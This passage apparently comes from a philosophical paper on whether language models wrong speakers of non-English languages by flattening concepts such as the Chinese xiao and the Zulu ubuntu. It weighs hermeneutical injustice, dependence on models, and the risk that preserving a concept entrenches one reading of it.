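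The base knowledge can also include things the model never learned. Liu and colleagues note that people may reasonably expect a general-purpose system to know about non-Western traditions even if its developers trained it only on English. The difference between losing a concept and never learning it therefore matters less morally than scientifically. The fabricated explanations that Uzor and colleagues found could count as erasing Igbo ideas even though the models had probably never learned those ideas.

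### Whether people have to rely on the model

Kay and colleagues say that generative models will shape collective knowledge if people come to treat them like web search or encyclopedias. *Equity Bias* (2026) describes the models as already working more and more like search engines, and so affecting which knowledge people see and believe. Mollema's argument requires some dependence of this kind, because answers about xiao couldn't displace anything if nobody used them.

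Researchers would have to study people to show that using a model changes their moral judgments. They could follow young Chinese speakers over several years and check whether those who often ask a model for family advice become less likely to condemn a son who pays for his parents' care but despises them. Heavy use alone wouldn't be enough evidence, since people can consult a model daily and ignore its views on their parents.

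Speakers can also be wronged when other people rely on the model. Wood's problem was that an official had power over her and couldn't understand her. Suppose a Zulu-speaking assault victim says that her attacker has lost his ubuntu and needs healing, and a police officer reads only a model's English summary. If the summary has her calling him "not human", the officer could take her concern for him as hatred. That would harm her even though she has kept her concept and never used the model.

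### Whether an accurate definition is enough

Models can often define a concept correctly when asked, so they don't seem to be ignorant of it. Keeping that knowledge separate may not wrong anyone either, just as a library doesn't wrong Akan speakers by shelving its books on Akan philosophy apart from its biology textbooks. Mollema argues that the harm comes from the concepts a model uses by default, which makes the definitions "beside the point".

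The reply is strongest for people who don't yet have the concept. A woman who grew up with the word xiao can ask about it by name. Her niece, who grew up speaking mostly English in Ohio, may feel that sending money to her father isn't enough but have no word to look up. This is close to the situation Fricker had in mind. A model that never mentions xiao unprompted won't help the niece, even if it can define the word well.

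The aunt has a smaller complaint. She can tell the model that she means xiao and not obedience, and a good model may then do well. But she has to do this each time, while someone asking about fairness in English doesn't. This extra work is the kind of adaptation criticized in the argument about language modelling bias. It is unfair, but much less serious than losing a concept.

### Whether preserving a concept could entrench it

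In a 1926 essay, the writer Lu Xun recalled a childhood picture book about people admired for their filial piety (xiao). One of them prepares to bury his small son alive so that there will be enough food for the boy's grandmother. Lu Xun wrote that the story put him off becoming a filial son and made him afraid that his father might want to be one. A developer trying to preserve xiao could end up reinforcing the version that frightened him.

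The danger is greatest if a developer asks only a few representatives what the concept means. The usual remedy for language modelling bias is to design tools with the community, but communities have hierarchies, and a panel of fathers might describe xiao differently from a panel of daughters-in-law. Liu and colleagues point out that stereotypes erase the diversity within a group. By that standard, a model that left Lu Xun out of its account of xiao would also erase that diversity.

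Preserving a concept is therefore the wrong goal if it means protecting one reading of it. In Fricker's own example, the women around Wood were changing their society's concepts. Many people had seen the professor's behaviour as flirting, and a duty to preserve existing concepts would have protected that view. A daughter whose parents use xiao to control her may be glad to find an English word such as "boundaries". She needs a model to give her an accurate account of both ideas, including the disputes about each, so that she can decide which one describes her situation.

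This reply works better for explanations than for advice. A model asked what to do can't always stay neutral between Confucius and Lu Xun, and the considerations it puts first will favour one side.

### Which empirical claims the arguments need

Hidden states that lie closer to English than to Chinese don't wrong anybody by themselves. An interpreter can think in English and still interpret well. None of the arguments depends on this closeness. The further claim, that the closeness shapes what a model writes, is of much use only to the argument about language modelling bias. If true, it would add one more example to those the critics already have of designs that favour English.

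Most of these arguments depend on the third claim, that the output lacks the concept's distinctive content. The charge of hermeneutical ignorance needs it, and so does the charge of language modelling bias when it concerns a concept like xiao. Mollema's argument needs both a version of the claim about what models say by default and the prediction about dependence. The charge of access injustice needs none of the three claims, because wrong casualty figures can harm people even when no concept is at stake.

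All of these arguments could therefore hold even if models turn out not to pivot through English. The cause of the loss would still affect who should do what. If English-like processing strips content from xiao, the developer has to change how it trains the model, and more Chinese text alone might not help. If a model was trained on too little Zulu text, someone has to supply more, and Zulu speakers would have good reason to ask who will own it and who will pay them for the work.
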